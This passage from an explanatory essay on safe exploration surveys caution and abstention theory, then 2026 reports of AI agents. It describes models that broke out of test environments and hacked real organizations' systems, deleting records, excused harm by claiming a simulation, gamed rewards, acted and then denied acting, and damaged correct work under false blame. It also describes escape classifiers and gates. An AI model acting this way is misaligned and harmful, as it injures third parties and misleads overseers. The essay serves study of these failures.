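Both methods rely on people to say what is safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained agents to discover what is safe themselves. In their first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten stand for the digits and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, "ask for help", always gives 0.25, but the agent isn't told what the action means. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters and gets no further rewards.

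The researchers train 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same data, starting from different random points. They then improve a policy over 100 rounds. In each round they draw $N$ networks, find the $k$ that predict the least reward, and adjust the policy to increase the reward those $k$ predict. The "1-of-20" setting is the most cautious they tried, and "10-of-10" averages all ten networks drawn.

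When the networks are given a picture of a boot, their predictions of the reward for answering "5" vary widely, and the worst of them is low. For the eleventh action, asking for help, every network predicts a reward of 0.25 whatever the picture. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explained in a 2021 version of the paper that this happens because training tends to shrink the weights for an action with constant reward. A policy that guards against the worst predictions therefore chooses to ask for help.

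A single network that chose the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. When it handled each picture separately, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters. The letters it tried to classify were mostly ones that resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". On familiar digits it asked less than 2% of the time, and all the policies were right on at least 96.9%. But when the researchers optimized one policy for all the clothing pictures together, the share on which it asked for help fell from 89% to 29%. A network that predicts a low reward for one picture may predict a high reward for another, so much of the disagreement averages out.

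Hubinger questioned whether networks trained by the same process would disagree when it matters. In these experiments they often did, though the networks were small and most of the unfamiliar pictures looked very different from digits. The agents also needed experience to become cautious. With 1% of the training data and slightly noisy rewards, extra pessimism did not lead them to ask for help, because the networks had not yet learned that the eleventh action gives a reliable reward. The effect of extra pessimism was stronger with 10% of the data than with all of it.

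In a second task, no action is always safe. The reward for labelling a picture as digit $a$ is $a+1$ if the label is correct and $-(a+2)/9$ if it is wrong. Blind guessing gives an average reward of −0.1 for every label, but higher labels carry larger gains and losses. When shown pictures of clothing, the cautious policies chose lower labels.

The last task is a driving game. The reward is 1 for each space the car moves forward, with a penalty of twice the car's speed when it hits an obstacle. During training, obstacles appear only beside the road. When they later appear on it, policies that average the networks' predictions almost always drive at full speed, as they did in training. More cautious policies drive more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalized from collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and a cautious policy gives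 those networks more weight.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that their optimization converges to a near-optimal policy for the chosen level of caution, given the networks' beliefs. They do not prove that those beliefs account for every danger. Their method also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about reward, so it does not apply to the fork between Heaven and Hell.

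### What each method needs and gives up

| | Abstaining outside a trusted region | SOOPER | Caution from many reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | A harmless action, a familiar starting point, $L$, the noise level and the horizon | A policy that is within budget under every plausible model, and limits on how complicated the dynamics are | Where every action leads, and how much caution is appropriate |
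| Reward given up | Up to 1 for each input outside the region | Whatever the best safe policy would earn beyond the prior policy after a switch | Correct guesses in unfamiliar cases, and speed on an empty road |
| Guarantee on harm | No single loss much above $L\ln T$ | Average cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | None |

How much reward the agent gives up also depends on the reward for the cautious action. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues raised the reward for asking for help from 0.25 to 0.5, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on nearly 8% of familiar digits. When they lowered the reward to 0.1, the policy asked less often about unfamiliar pictures too. An agent that weighs caution against reward can therefore become reckless if the reward for caution is too small.

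### When doing nothing is harmful

Liaw and Plaut's guarantee requires abstaining to be harmless for every input. But a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation, or a car that stops in the fast lane, can cause harm. Wendl and colleagues similarly call an earlier method restrictive because it relies on an emergency stop that can in effect stop time in any state.

Without a harmless action, the Heaven or Hell argument applies again. Suppose that for some unfamiliar input, the agent loses $D$ by committing and nothing by abstaining in one world, and the losses are reversed in a second world. Whatever the agent does, its expected loss is at least $D/2$ in one of the two worlds. Measuring how unfamiliar the input is does not help, because the agent has no safer action to take.

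A missed opportunity can do as much damage as a harmful action. Liaw and Plaut cap the benefit of committing at 1, so abstaining once never forgoes more than that. This cap is reasonable for a delivery robot but not for a system that decides whether to issue a tsunami warning. They also caution that systems designed to abstain may become too conservative or rely too much on human supervision.

An agent can sometimes learn when its usual fallback is unsafe. In one version of the digit task, a signal showed whether help was available. The reward for asking was 1/20 if it was and −11/9 if it wasn't, as low as for the worst mistake. On unfamiliar pictures, the cautious policies often asked when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low-numbered labels. But they had seen both cases, with rewards, during training. An agent that had only seen help succeed would have had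 no evidence that asking could be unsafe.

When stopping takes time, the agent has to be careful before it needs the fallback. In the driving game, braking lowers the speed by only one unit and takes effect on the next move. The car can travel three spaces per move but sees only two ahead, so at full speed it can hit an obstacle it could not see when it last had a chance to brake.

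## 2025 and 2026: what the theorems say about trained AI agents

Few of the agents described so far resemble those that companies deploy in 2026, most of which are language models with tools for running code, browsing websites, sending messages or making payments. Developers train these newer agents partly by reinforcement learning, which raises the question of how much of the theory applies to them.

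### An agent that explores before its release

The agent in the 2020 theorem of Cohen and colleagues never stops learning and has to become optimal in every computable environment. A language-model agent explores mostly during training. It attempts a task many times in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the developers can restore after each attempt, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever earned more reward. After release, the model usually doesn't change until the developers train a new version.

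This agent isn't guaranteed to do well in every computable environment, and the proof that an agent must try everything depends on that guarantee. The agent can therefore go forever without deleting a company's records, even though deleting them would lead to permanently high reward in some possible environment. So it doesn't follow that the agent must end up destroyed or incapacitated. That conclusion also wouldn't follow for an agent with a finite life, because the theorem puts no limit on how long the destruction can take.

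The Heaven or Hell argument still applies to trained agents, because it concerns a single choice and requires neither an infinite life nor optimality. Suppose a user tells an agent to free up space by erasing one of two unlabelled disks, and one of them holds the only copy of a firm's accounts. If the agent can't tell them apart, it can avoid a gamble only by asking someone or leaving both disks alone. A language model starts with far more knowledge than the agents in the theorems. Its training data includes many written accounts of accidents, so it can know that deleting a database is usually a bad idea without having done it. But many permanent mistakes depend on particular facts, such as which disk holds the accounts, that a model can't learn from general reading.

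Risk also accumulates across a trained agent's runs. Each run is short, but a developer may run a model millions of times, and the horizon that matters to everyone else covers all of those runs. If each task carries a one in a million risk of an irreparable mistake, an agent that does a thousand tasks has a 0.1% chance of making one. A million copies that each do a thousand tasks would make about a thousand such mistakes in total.

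More of the theory would apply if agents kept learning after deployment. The training algorithm could then discover what an untested action does only after some copy had taken it in an environment that nobody can reset. An algorithm with the usual regret guarantees for finite environments would have to keep retrying actions that look inferior. With many copies, the learner would survive an accident that destroyed one of them, and the others could learn to avoid the same accident, but a person whose data that copy had deleted would still have lost it.

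### Resets depend on containment

Plaut and colleagues class periodic resets with the other assumptions that make every error recoverable. They argue that training agents entirely in controlled settings, where this assumption holds, does not solve the problem, because a sufficiently general agent will still meet novel situations once people deploy it, and models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

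A reset also has to restore everything the agent has affected. Developers can restore the files in a sandbox, and even the agent itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company saw signs that a model in training was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy. But developers can't undo a message that has reached a stranger by restoring a saved copy, so the assumption that training and testing are recoverable depends on keeping the agent inside the sandbox.

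Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which this failed. Claude models were taking tests of their hacking ability built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. One model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, which resetting the test could not undo.

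The four incidents illustrate failed containment rather than the 2020 theorem. The models were trying to finish an assigned exercise. Their actions did not result from exploring in order to learn or from a requirement to be optimal in every environment. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

Seven runs are a tiny share of the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic later searched, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The share was much higher in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In both sets of tests, the models ran without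 the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases.

A sandbox can also fail when its builders have configured it correctly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's earlier disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

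### What an agent learns where nothing is permanent

Resets may also affect what an agent comes to expect. Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that its surroundings were not real, which was true in training. Such excuses became rarer as training went on. Anthropic has not found a definitive cause for the behaviour in the incidents.

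Mythos 5 was also the model in the incident that worries Anthropic most. It kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Separate copies of the model that saw single pieces of that evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to judge the systems real. When researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

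By contrast, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would have stopped if it had assigned even a moderate probability to the systems being real, provided that its reward counted harm to strangers.

Two of the other incidents bear on whether agents would ask for help. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned that assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a safe fallback by trying to abort its task, and it broke into outside systems after that failed.

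In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the test doesn't establish what they would do in a real one.

### Knowing when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents on ordinary office tasks that they should not finish. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing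 at random scores at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back in 59.1% of those that did not. Developers have since released stronger models, but these won't necessarily do better on this test. From one generation to the next, the Claude models improved at holding back by 13 percentage points and the Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at holding back.

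In the theory, an agent asks for help once it detects that its models disagree or that its situation is unfamiliar. In these tests, agents often failed for reasons other than poor detection. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent that reason. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

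Some agents stopped too late. When told to cancel a flight and rebook it, seven models cancelled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't.

The agents were also no more careful when a task would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of the tasks that asked only for information. Liu and colleagues conclude that the prospect of an irreversible mistake makes no difference to the agents. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the tasks that involved a change included some that are easy to undo, such as creating a file, as well as bank transfers.

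### When looking is the irreversible step

Checking the facts before acting can do harm, though people usually assume it doesn't. A laboratory test may use up the only sample, and a read receipt tells the sender that someone has seen the message. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents notice when looking removes an option, using 60 small puzzles about time travel. The agent can read some records and then travel back once to change the past, but whatever it has read stays true.

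In one puzzle, a dragon dance takes place only if the dragon's head is on the troupe's van and the troupe goes to the right gate. A notice names the gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head is still in the hall. An agent that reads only the notice can travel back in time, load the head and succeed for certain. An agent that looks at the photo first has a 70% chance of seeing the head in the hall, which makes loading it impossible. Looking at the photo first therefore reduces the agent's chance of success to 30%.

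Thirty of the puzzles contained a trap like this photo. DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4% of episodes, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%, and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in 72%. Sonnet succeeded in 67% of episodes, compared with 91% for the best possible policy. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when a rule made reading harmless.

Those three models understood the rule but failed to apply it in time. After reading a record that blocked the change they needed, they nearly always either gave up on the change or attempted it while predicting failure. In one case, Haiku worked out that travelling at once would succeed with probability 0.6 and that reading the record might make the task impossible. It read the record anyway, which cut its chance of success to 0.3.

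Adding one sentence to the rules about how reading a record can make some changes impossible removed between a third and a half of these three models' mistakes. When the same reminder appeared under every record, they read the harmful record in only 1% to 6% of episodes. This reminder worked as well as notes that named what reading each record would make permanent, so the models could work out those effects for themselves. No reminder helped GPT-4o-mini.

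The best policy in these puzzles is Bayes-optimal, and it weighs what it could lose by reading against what it could gain. BayesExp, the 2013 agent that seeks out information without regard to what it might lose, would fall for such traps whenever it explored. The models made a similar mistake, but they seem to have assumed that they had nothing to lose by reading. The puzzles are artificial, a language model drafted them, and the author is the only person who has checked them. Rewording the rule also changed the rates, raising Sonnet's by 21 points, so the exact percentages mean little outside this test.

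### Making the software ask

If an agent does not reliably stop by itself, the software that connects it to its tools can stop it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *YOU'RE RIGHT, LET ME FIX IT*, tried this in 365 tasks where the agent starts with correct work and is then falsely told that the work caused a later failure. The agent can find evidence that supports the work but cannot get the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more information.

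Fourteen models damaged the work in 12.5% to 60% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in about 20%, and in more than half of those runs it had first cited the evidence that the work was sound. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a setting after recognizing that this would take a website's secure connection offline.

The researchers then tested three remedies on two of the models, each running in four different sets of agent software:

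| Remedy | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.89% |
| A written rule that demands new, checkable evidence before any rollback or deletion | 13.15% |
| A gate that withholds destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time | 11.91% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent seems to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence | 10.82% |

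The second remedy, the confirmation gate, cut harmful over-correction by about 72%. The written rule cut it by nearly as much, even though nothing enforced the rule. This fits Zhang's finding that a timely reminder is often enough.

Every accusation in the study was false, however, so software that blocked all changes would have eliminated the damage. The figures therefore don't show how often the gate would prevent a justified repair. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) measured both safety and usability in a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families. Its checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and usability was 75% to 92% in scenarios where the agent had permission to act.

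Like the rules that make Kosoy's agent and the agent of Plaut and colleagues ask a mentor, a gate is fixed and applies whatever the learned part of the agent would choose. But those agents ask when they are uncertain or somewhere unfamiliar, while a gate intervenes when an action belongs to a category that someone has marked as destructive. People must therefore know in advance which actions are dangerous, and few would think to mark reading a record. The person who confirms an action may also be the one who made the false accusation, which would make the mentor the source of the danger.

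### Are the assumptions too remote?

Plaut and colleagues argue that their theory supports a practical design in which an agent recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks for help. They consider it most suitable where people already work alongside the machine, as when a doctor oversees an AI surgeon or a backup driver sits in an autonomous car. Occasional requests for guidance add little burden in these settings. On this view, a theorem is useful because it identifies what a safe learner needs, even if nobody builds the exact agent in the proof.

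One objection is that the theorems' assumptions are too far from real systems to guide anyone. This is largely right about the 2020 theorem, because no developer has adopted its premise as a goal. The objection is weaker against the Heaven or Hell argument, which assumes very little. It is also weaker against the warning that being able to reset is itself an assumption, because the incidents of 2026 bore that warning out.

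The guarantees for agents that ask for help are the hardest to transfer. Local generalization, for instance, requires a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. A language-model agent's situation consists of thousands of words, and changing one can reverse what the agent should do. The two tasks in each of Liu and colleagues' pairs differ by such a change. An agent that judged familiarity by wording alone would treat the second task as familiar and go ahead without asking for help. A better measure would have to distinguish the tasks by the differences that affect what the agent should do, and finding one may be as hard as understanding the tasks.

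The theory also explains little about agents that notice a problem and carry on anyway, because its agents always follow their rule for asking. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame incentives, since most benchmarks reward an agent for finishing, and guessing a missing detail can score better than asking about it. They cite an observation that some graders give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

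One usable idea from the theorems is to count queries separately from reward, as Plaut and colleagues do. Their agent never loses reward by asking, and the designer can see both numbers. Developers have begun to change the incentives in a different way. Anthropic now trains models on some deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. In a separate test, more of this training made the models less likely to argue away inconvenient evidence.
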